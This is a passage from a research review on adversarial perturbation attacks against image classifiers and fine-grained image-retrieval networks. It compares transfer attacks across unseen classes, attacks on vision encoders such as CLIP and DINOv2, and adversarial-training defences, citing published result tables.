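The second experiment removes that requirement. The victim was an ImageNet-trained ResNet with its convolutional layers frozen and a new head for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The attacker knew the feature extractor but not the new head, its classes or their number. The attack instead used the original ImageNet head and pushed each image towards one of the ImageNet classes that this head ranked highly for it. It therefore did not need the victim's head, but it still relied on class-prediction weights for other classes. The class-score attacks on unseen birds likewise had access to the victim's features but used other classes.

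At a budget of 8 with 80 steps, the attack raised the victim's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Gaussian noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, about half of the attack's increase. The victim was probably fragile because it applied frozen ImageNet features to images enlarged from 32 pixels wide. Even so, random noise might also have produced part of the error increase in the bird and pedestrian experiments, which had no such control.

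Abdelkader and colleagues also varied the ImageNet class that the attack targeted. Targeting classes that were already likely for the clean image gave higher error rates than targeting unlikely ones. This is evidence against targeting the least likely class when the true class is absent. A wrong class that is already likely is probably near the image in feature space, so the attack can reach it within the budget, and moving towards it may also push the image across nearby boundaries of the unknown head.

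### Training an attack across datasets

In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) wanted an attack for any image an attacker might intercept, whatever its classes or size. They object that the class correspondence matrix requires extensive querying of the victim before the attack. Their method, Image Classification Eraser (ICE), uses no information about the victim.

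ICE trains a special surrogate whose only purpose is to produce perturbations that work on other models. Each round of training has two levels:

1. The surrogate processes an image from one of several source datasets, and the attack changes the pixels in the direction that makes the surrogate's prediction more uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which needs no label.
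2. Ordinary classifiers trained on that dataset process the perturbed image. The training then adjusts the surrogate so that the next perturbation will raise their loss further.

The surrogate has 1,000 outputs by default, but they need not correspond to real classes. It learns to turn its uncertainty into a perturbation that causes errors in other networks.

Qin and colleagues noticed that ICE produced almost the same texture for every image, dominated by one sine wave in each colour channel. They therefore developed a second method, the Sine Attack, which learns only nine numbers that set the frequencies, directions and phases of the three waves. At test time, the attack keeps only the sign of each wave, turning the waves into stripes that change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount.

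For the test on birds, both methods learned only from CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on it, a source very different from CUB. The table gives the percentage of bird photographs that the victim models had classified correctly but misclassified after each attack, with a perturbation budget of 15.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 14.4 | 22.7 | 32.6 |
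| Universal perturbation | 18.2 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| Cross-domain attack (RAP) | 45.9 | 60.5 | 72.6 |
| ICE | 47.9 | 66.8 | 87.3 |
| Sine Attack | 50.3 | 92.5 | 95.2 |

A striped pattern fitted to ten classes of tiny images fooled two of the three bird classifiers on more than 90% of photographs. The pattern is defined by only nine numbers, which can encode hardly anything about classes, seen or unseen, so it must exploit a sensitivity these networks share.

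The victim models were weak, though, classifying only 48% to 55% of clean bird images correctly at an input width of 112 pixels. Qin and colleagues also did not report results for random noise for comparison. Against four stronger victims, standard ImageNet classifiers tested on 392 classes absent from the sources, the Sine Attack succeeded on 23.8% to 43.3% of images and ICE on 30.5% to 38.3%, even though the methods now learned from three source datasets. The bird figures probably overstate how effective stripes could be against a good retrieval network.

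Much of the strength of both methods comes from using the whole perturbation budget. ICE's last step moves each pixel by the full budget in the direction the attack had already moved it. Without that step, ICE's success rate against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 fell from 71.5% to 23.3%.

### Steering by an example image

A targeted generator needs an input that specifies the target. Many generators use a class embedding, a vector that represents the class and is taken, for example, from its name or from the surrogate's last layers. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) argue in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* that such embeddings tie a generator to the classes it was trained on. Their cross-domain multi-targeted attack (CD-MTA) instead gives the generator a photograph of the target.

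The generator takes two images, a source image to perturb and a target image to imitate. It merges their features in a way that preserves the position of each part of the target, then outputs a perturbation with a budget of 16. Training minimises

$$1 - \frac{F(x')\cdot F(x_t)}{\lVert F(x')\rVert\,\lVert F(x_t)\rVert}$$

where $F$ is a middle layer of the surrogate, $x'$ the perturbed source and $x_t$ the target image. A second loss rewards the generator when its own encoder extracts similar features from the perturbed image and the target. Neither loss contains a class label. BIA, the untargeted generator discussed earlier, pushes the features of an image away from their clean values, and CD-MTA pulls them towards those of another image.

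Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it with targets from the other 800 and from datasets of birds, cars and aircraft. They compared it with CGNC, which receives a text embedding of the class name, and GAKer, which receives an example image but processes it with the surrogate's late, class-specific layers. The table gives the percentage of images that the victim models assigned to the target class, averaged over those models, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. The ImageNet column excludes the attack on the surrogate.

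| Attack | 800 ImageNet classes | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a class at random | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| CGNC | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| GAKer | 13.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| CD-MTA | 28.5 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

On the fine-grained datasets, the two earlier generators did little better than chance, while CD-MTA hit the intended species, car or aircraft 12% to 17% of the time. These rates are modest, but hitting one bird species out of 200 is far harder than causing any error. With the other two surrogates, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, the averages ranged from 7.6% to 15.0%. Training against all three surrogates together added about five percentage points on the fine-grained datasets.

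To check their explanation, Gonçalves and colleagues aimed each generator only at the 800 unseen classes and counted how many of the misclassified images were assigned to the 200 seen ones. With random noise, about 20% were, matching the seen classes' share of all classes. The figure was about 30% with CGNC and GAKer, and close to the noise level with CD-MTA. CGNC and GAKer evidently biased misclassifications somewhat toward seen classes, but an excess of ten points is too small to explain their near-zero success rates, so they must also have failed in other ways.

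The 800 ImageNet classes are unseen only by the generator. The surrogate is an ImageNet classifier whose features already separate those classes, which may partly explain why CD-MTA did better on them than on birds.

Success on unseen classes fell, both on ImageNet and on the fine-grained datasets, when the loss used the surrogate's class scores or last feature maps instead of a middle layer. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute this to the class-specific bias of late layers. This attack, BIA and the Feature Distribution Attack have different objectives, but all three transferred better from middle layers than from the output. Retrieval normally compares feature vectors from the end of the network, so the best layer to attack on a surrogate may not be the one the victim uses for ranking.

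### What earlier tests gave away

Gonçalves and colleagues also argue that earlier work on targeted attacks across datasets, including that of Naseer and colleagues, leaked data. In those experiments, the generator was trained on images from one dataset, but the surrogate that supplied its loss had been trained on the victim's dataset, which included the supposedly unknown target classes. This criticism doesn't apply to the untargeted tests on birds, cars and aircraft, where the surrogates were ImageNet classifiers.

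Many attacks other than targeted generators have this problem. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) list many well-known transfer attacks whose surrogates and victims shared training data and labels, usually because both were standard ImageNet models. To measure how much this helps an attack, they collected about two million photographs from the web and used them for new surrogates with 2, 14 or about 25 classes. They trained perturbation generators against these surrogates and tested the generators on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the victims' loss of accuracy in percentage points. In the last column, the surrogates had the same data and classes as the victims.

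| Surrogates | 14 classes, new data | About 25 classes, new data | 1,000 classes, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, ResNet-18 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

Surrogates that shared all of the victim's classes and images reduced its accuracy by 4 to 14 points more than surrogates with about 25 classes. An attacker with a fortieth of the victim's classes and none of its images still kept most of the effect. In the first group of surrogates, using only two classes cut the loss of accuracy to 33.63 points. More classes usually made the attack stronger, which would be expected if each extra row of the classification head gave it another direction in which to perturb an image. But surrogates with more classes also trained on more images, so the number of rows may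 not be the cause.

This experiment doesn't test unseen classes directly, because Jalwana and colleagues attacked images from six classes that the surrogates with 14 and 25 classes had all been trained on. But it does indicate how much shared data may contribute to published transfer rates, including those for pedestrians.

### General image encoders

Recent systems often take their feature vectors from a general encoder, such as CLIP or DINOv2, trained on very large image collections without a fixed list of classes. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on images alone. Such encoders have no class-prediction weights, so an attack computed on one cannot be misdirected by weights learned for other classes.

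Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on image retrieval in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. Their attack subtracts an average feature vector from the feature vectors of the clean and perturbed images, then lowers the cosine similarity of the results. They tested it on DINOv2 with photographs of Oxford landmarks, limiting the root-mean-square change to about 2.6 on the scale from 0 to 255. At the medium difficulty level, mAP fell from 67.3% to 1.1% for the smallest model and from 72.9% to 7.5% for the largest.

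As printed, the attack has the same zero gradient at the start as ODFA, but the results show that the code got past it.

This was a white-box attack, and a general encoder offers little protection against one. Pulfer and colleagues measured how much an attack through one task's head damages another task, although they did not run a class-score attack on retrieval. On the smallest DINOv2 model, an attack through a classification head lowered the score for segmentation, which labels every pixel, from 81.4 to 19.8. Attacking the encoder's summary vector directly lowered it to 19.2. An attack through an irrelevant head can therefore do nearly as much damage as an attack on the features. The effect was weaker in the other direction. An attack on segmentation left classification accuracy at 40.6%, compared with 7.9% for the attack on the summary vector. Both heads had learned the same object classes,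 so the experiment tests transfer between tasks, not between classes.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked CLIP with a budget of only 2, using neither labels nor text. One part of their loss changes the image's feature vector, and another changes the attention weights, which the transformer uses to relate parts of the image to each other. In a search for captions matching perturbed photographs from COCO, a standard set of captioned images, the top result was wrong for 99.81% of the photographs. Changing the feature vector alone was just as effective, while changing only the attention weights gave 97.10%.

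The same perturbations hardly transferred to other models. On a second dataset, Flickr30K, Silva and colleagues applied perturbations computed on one CLIP model to a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder and to two other models that relate images to text. When the photograph was the query, the combined attack succeeded in 2.4% to 6.4% of cases. Even SGA, a rival method that also altered the text, reached at most 11.24%. All these models learned from broad collections of captioned images, so unfamiliar classes probably don't explain the low success rates. Differences between networks can evidently keep a small perturbation from transferring even when no class is missing.

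Attacks computed on CLIP can transfer better when they are universal and have a larger budget, as in the X-Transfer experiments on cars described earlier. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports targeted universal attacks computed on CLIP and applied to CIFAR-100 classifiers. Their success rate varied greatly with the target class. It was at least 85% on all seven victims for "bicycle", but for "road" it was 14.6% to 26.5% on the five convolutional networks and about 90% on the two transformers.

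Fine-tuning matters for fine-grained retrieval because a bird system may well start from a public encoder and continue training it on birds. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public models and tested them on versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows the remaining accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes.

| Encoder | Attack | Only a new head trained | Small adapters trained | All weights trained |
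|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Features | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2 | Class scores | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Features | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE | Class scores | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Features | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN | Class scores | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

MAE and MSN are two other encoders trained without labels. Training all the weights removed most of the vulnerability to attack, while adapters, which add a small number of trainable weights to a frozen network, removed little. Against fine-tuned models, the class-score attack was at least as strong as the feature attack in every case. However, the class-score attack used a head trained on the same ImageNet classes as the victim models, an advantage an attacker would lack with unseen bird classes.

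### From wrong labels to wrong neighbours

Except in the landmark and caption searches, the victim models in this section are classifiers trained on the classes of the attacked images, as in the generator tests. A retrieval network probably forms looser clusters for unseen species than for those it was trained on, which could make it easier to move a query away from its true matches. But a loose cluster may also spread the true matches over a wide region, so that some stay close to the query wherever the attack moves it.

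A classifier's error rate can also understate or overstate the damage to a ranking. If a perturbation moves the features of a school bus image in among those of ambulances, the victim classifiers used by Inkawhich and colleagues would still correctly label it a large vehicle, but a search for other school buses would fail. Conversely, an image that has just crossed a class boundary counts as an error even if all its nearest neighbours are still correct.

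The targeted methods also need some adaptation. A retrieval system returns images instead of class names, so an attacker can't fill in the correspondence matrix as described. They could instead submit photographs of seen species and note which gallery images come back. This would identify related unseen birds without naming them. CD-MTA needs only one photograph of the wrong bird to define its target.

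The usual CUB split allows a direct test of how disjoint classes affect transfer in retrieval. A researcher could divide the 100 training species into two groups of 50, train the victim on the first group, and train one surrogate on each group. The researcher would then add perturbations from each surrogate to query images of the 100 test species and measure the victim's Recall@1. If the surrogate trained on the other 50 species lowered Recall@1 less, the difference would measure the effect of training on different classes, since the type of image, the architecture and the test species would be the same. Both surrogates should start from different pretrained weights than the victim, because shared starting weights could make perturbations transfer regardless of the species.

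## Whether adversarial training on seen classes protects unseen ones

Adversarial training is a common defence against the attacks described so far. The developer perturbs the training images and trains the network to handle them correctly. In retrieval, the perturbed training images all come from seen classes, but the attacker's queries may show unseen ones. In published tests, some of the protection carries over to unseen classes, but the tests don't measure how much is lost.

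### Perturbing one image of a pair

A classifier's loss depends on one image and its label. A metric loss depends on two or three images at once, so the most damaging change to one image depends on the others. Perturbing the whole training set together would be too expensive, so Panum and colleagues perturb one image in each pair or triplet. For two images $x$ and $x_1$ of the same class and a metric loss $\ell$, training solves

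$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,\,x_1)}\ \max_{\lVert z-x_1\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\,x,\,z)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $z$ is the perturbed version of $x_1$. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch that contains exactly two images of each selected class.
2. Perturb one image of each same-class pair, with a random start and a single gradient step, to push the two feature vectors apart.
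3. Update the weights to pull them back together.

The method leaves images from other classes unperturbed, because training can become unstable when the distances to them get too small. It uses labels only to determine which images form a pair, and it has no class-prediction weights.

### Why protection could carry over

Panum and colleagues give a condition under which perturbing a query cannot change which gallery image is nearest to it. Let $L$ be the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that the feature vector can move per unit of pixel change. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ then moves the query's feature vector by at most $L\epsilon$, so its distance to any gallery image changes by at most $L\epsilon$. The gap between its distances to the nearest image and to any other image therefore shrinks by at most $2L\epsilon$. If every such gap was larger than $2L\epsilon$ before the perturbation,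 the same image remains nearest.

Suppose a query's feature vector is at distance 0.50 from its nearest correct match and 0.70 from the nearest wrong one. The lead is 0.20, so the match is safe as long as the perturbation moves the vector by less than 0.10. A query from an unseen species might have a lead of only 0.06, because training never separated that species from its neighbours, so a movement of just over 0.03 could change the result.

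Adversarial training can protect unseen classes less well even if it makes the network equally smooth everywhere. It may instead smooth the network only around images like those it was trained on. Panum and colleagues showed that feature vectors move less after adversarial training, but they used a synthetic dataset with two classes, both of which were in the training set.

### Results on birds, cars and products

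The defence was tested on the unseen halves of CUB and Cars-196, and on Stanford Online Products (SOP), a dataset of eBay listing photographs with more than 11,000 product classes in each half. The attack was the five-step one described earlier, with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale). The table gives Recall@1 in percent.

| Dataset | Loss | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended |
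|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Contrastive | 59.1 | 58.2 | 3.9 | 20.3 |
| CUB | Triplet | 59.3 | 53.4 | 4.0 | 16.9 |
| Cars | Contrastive | 74.0 | 72.1 | 1.4 | 35.7 |
| Cars | Triplet | 74.0 | 71.9 | 0.7 | 36.2 |
| SOP | Contrastive | 71.8 | 66.7 | 0.7 | 53.6 |
| SOP | Triplet | 69.6 | 64.0 | 0.2 | 39.3 |

Adversarial training on seen bird classes made the network about five times as accurate on attacked photographs of unseen classes. With the contrastive loss, this training lowered clean Recall@1 by less than one percentage point. But a very small perturbation still reduced the defended network's accuracy to about a third of its clean level.

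With the same loss, the defended network kept 35% of its clean accuracy on birds (CUB), 50% on cars (Cars) and 80% on products (SOP). The product network trained on over a hundred times as many classes as either of the others, which may well give more general protection. Without the defence, Recall@1 under attack was lower for products than for birds, so products are not simply harder to attack. However, birds and cars differ by 15 points although they have almost the same number of training classes, and the product dataset also has far more training images. Training on 25, 50 and 100 bird species with the same total number of photographs would separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images.

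The figures for the defended models are probably too high, because a five-step attack is fairly short. Ke tested several defences on CUB and found that Recall@1 tended to fall further as the number of attack steps increased.

### Training an ensemble

Ke's ensemble adversarial training uses several networks, apparently three, and works as follows:

1. Split the training images at random into as many parts as there are networks, and train each network on all parts but one.
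2. Perturb each training image to move its feature vectors away from their clean values in all the networks at once.
3. Train each network on a weighted mix of clean and perturbed images.
4. At test time, let each network predict a label and choose the most common one.

Sharing the perturbations exposes each network to the others' weaknesses. The vote also has no gradient for an attacker to follow, though the separate networks still do. Because the vote is over labels, a retrieval system could use it only if its gallery were labeled.

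Ke tested only on unseen classes, using the usual split for Cars. For CUB, Ke trained on 2,944 photographs of the first 100 species and tested on 3,089 photographs of the others. These are about half the usual numbers, which suggests that Ke used an older version of the dataset. For In-Shop, a clothing dataset, Ke trained on 25,882 photographs of 3,997 items and tested on 14,218 photographs of other items. Ke used a budget of 16 for training and 8 for testing, with ten steps in both cases.

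The comparison covers four defences that Ke adapted from classification. Plain adversarial training uses perturbed images, Mix-Up uses blends of two images, and interpolated adversarial training combines the two. TRADES trains on clean images while penalising any difference between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. The table gives Recall@1 in percent for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, with the clean value before the slash and the attacked value after it.

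| Defence | CUB | Cars | In-Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.27 / 7.16 | 51.40 / 5.52 | 60.97 / 16.25 |
| Adversarial training | 53.24 / 17.98 | 39.97 / 14.15 | 57.29 / 38.06 |
| Mix-Up | 51.66 / 8.77 | 45.00 / 7.26 | 60.77 / 16.66 |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 51.36 / 12.32 | 56.02 / 14.41 | 57.98 / 38.27 |
| TRADES | 55.87 / 10.81 | 58.59 / 6.57 | 63.37 / 11.36 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 52.78 / 24.02 | 54.68 / 22.80 | 58.69 / 43.16 |

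Under attack, the ensemble beat the next-best defence by 6 points on CUB, 8 on Cars and 5 on In-Shop. With BN-Inception on CUB, it scored 25.50%, compared with 21.75% for plain adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images fell by half a point on CUB and 2.3 points on In-Shop, but rose on Cars. Running several networks also multiplies the computation required.

The gain on clean car images means little because the undefended model was weak. It was trained with the Proxy Anchor loss, and models trained with that loss in other work have reached 88.3% on the same test classes. Ke did not compare the ensemble with Panum and colleagues' defence, arguing that the defence needs labelled reference images. The two sets of results are hard to compare anyway, because Ke studied clustering, where an attacker can perturb every image rather than only the query, and allowed a perturbation budget three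 times as large.

Part of the ensemble's advantage may come from voting. Ke trained three networks separately and combined them by the same vote, which gave an attacked Recall@1 of 17.91% on CUB. It is unclear whether those three were adversarially trained. If they were, voting added nothing, because a single adversarially trained network did equally well. Otherwise, voting alone protected unseen birds as well as adversarial training did. Sharing perturbations between the networks raised the figure to 21.46%, and giving them different training data raised it to 24.02%.

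### Stronger perturbations and the cost to clean retrieval

Adversarial training of retrieval networks can fail altogether through model collapse. *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a collapsed network places all images so close together that it can no longer distinguish matches from other images. Model collapse differs from neural collapse, which keeps the classes far apart. Adversarial training makes model collapse more likely because it makes the training examples harder.

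*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) perturbs each triplet only up to a chosen level of difficulty. Tian and colleagues object that weaker perturbations give weaker protection. Their method strengthens the attack by perturbing the query separately from the other images in the triplet, and adds a safeguard against collapse.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports that these defences lower Recall@1 on clean images by about 15 to 26 points on CUB and SOP, with the later defences using a perturbation budget of 8. Panum and colleagues reported far smaller losses with a budget of 2.6. For bird retrieval, losing 20 points on ordinary queries may not be worthwhile unless attacks are frequent.

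### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Some researchers use adversarial examples mainly to improve clean retrieval. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2022) argue in *Advancing Deep Metric Learning Through Multiple Batch Norms And Multi-Targeted Adversarial Examples* that clean and perturbed images have different statistics, and that mixing them harms a network's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale features using averages over the training images. Their method, MDProp, gives each kind of image its own normalisation layers and uses only the layers for clean images at test time. It perturbs some training images to resemble one other class and some to resemble several at once.

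On unseen birds, MDProp raised a ResNet-50's clean Recall@1 from 62.80% to 65.75%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 61.73%. Under attack with a budget of 0.01, Recall@1 was 32.96% without a defence, 38.88% with ordinary adversarial training and 57.27% with MDProp. On cars, the attack lowered the MDProp-trained network's Recall@1 from 83.81% to 80.25%.

These results look much better than those of Panum and colleagues, but Singh and colleagues used a much weaker attack. It pulled each query towards an image of one other class instead of pushing it away from a true match. Its 20 steps also appear to have been so small that a pixel could reach the limit only if every step changed it in the same direction. The undefended bird network kept 32.96% under this attack, whereas the attack of Panum and colleagues left a similar network with only 3.9% on the same budget. Even with ten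 times the budget, Singh and colleagues' attack left the undefended car network with 17.80%. Their results show that MDProp improves clean retrieval of unseen classes and resists this kind of attack, but not that it would resist a strong one.

### The missing comparison with seen classes

Panum and colleagues, Ke, and Singh and colleagues do not report attacked accuracy on new photographs of the training classes, so we cannot determine from their results whether protection weakens on unseen classes, or by how much. For example, the defended bird network of Panum and colleagues had a Recall@1 of 20.3% on attacked photographs of unseen species. If its Recall@1 on attacked new photographs of the training species were 22%, the protection would have carried over almost completely, whereas a figure of 50% would mean that most of it was tied to the training species.

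The held-out photographs proposed earlier for comparing class-score and feature attacks would fill this gap too. The researcher should report both Recall@1 and how far the attack moves the feature vectors. If the vectors moved equally far for seen and unseen birds but Recall@1 was lower for the unseen ones, that would mean the network is equally smooth for both and unseen species have smaller leads. If the vectors moved farther for unseen birds, that would mean the smoothing had failed to carry over.

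Panum and colleagues also describe a training method that could reduce the dependence on seen classes. It keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty on the greatest distance that a permitted perturbation can move an image's feature vector. This penalty requires no labels, so a developer could apply it to unlabelled photographs of species outside the training set, such as those already in the gallery.

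*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests adversarially trained versions of CLIP, an encoder with broader training, on image retrieval without further training for that task. Under attack, ordinary CLIP's mAP was close to zero, while the robust versions scored significantly higher. On clean images, they scored only slightly lower than ordinary CLIP. Protection can evidently carry over to a new task, but CLIP's training data are so broad that probably few of the test subjects were new to it.

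### Networks that depend less on the training classes

Another approach is to make the features less specific to the seen classes. Two recent methods do this, and both greatly improve clean retrieval of unseen classes.

Wang and colleagues' 2025 method, AdvRF, builds on their criticism of class supervision. It trains a retrieval network together with a second network that redraws images. The retrieval network outputs a map marking the regions that distinguish similar objects. The second network redraws the marked regions using features from the rest of the image, and vice versa. It learns to reduce its redrawing errors, while the retrieval network learns to produce maps that increase them. "Adversarial" in the method's name refers to these opposing objectives, not to perturbed queries.

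The second network learns from pixels, so its features encode appearance instead of class membership. An additional loss pulls the retrieval network's feature vector towards the average of those features over the marked regions. Only the retrieval network runs at test time. On unseen birds, Recall@1 rose from 66.3% with classification training alone to 76.6%. A redrawing network alone reached only 62.2%, because its features also encode the background.

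*Learning to Parameterize Visual Attributes for Open-set Fine-grained Retrieval* (Wang, Chang et al., 2023) introduces VAPNet, which enlarges random patches of an image and describes each with a list of numbers intended to capture attributes such as a spotted wing. The network must produce a matching description from the same place in the full image, which forces it to represent details it could ignore if it were trained only to classify. Recall@1 on unseen classes rose from 69.5% to 76.2% for birds and from 89.3% to 94.8% for cars. AdvRF's published comparison omits VAPNet, whose results are within a point of AdvRF's on birds, cars and aircraft.

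Neither the AdvRF paper nor the VAPNet paper tests resistance to attack, and high accuracy on clean images doesn't show it. In the experiments of Panum and colleagues, the undefended car network was more accurate than the bird network on clean images but less accurate under attack. Both methods keep a classification loss on the seen classes, so an attacker with the full trained model could still use the class-prediction weights.

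But those weights might be less useful to the attacker. If the new features distinguish unseen birds along directions that the differences between seen-class weights don't cover, a class-score attack should disturb the ranking less. A feature attack would not have this limitation. It might even become stronger, because features that capture finer visual detail could also be more sensitive to small pixel changes.

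Running both kinds of attack on AdvRF and its classification-only baseline would test this. If AdvRF kept a larger share of its clean Recall@1 than the baseline under the class-score attack but not under the feature attack, the likely reason would be that it depends less on the seen classes. If it kept a larger share under both, the network would probably be harder to perturb in general.
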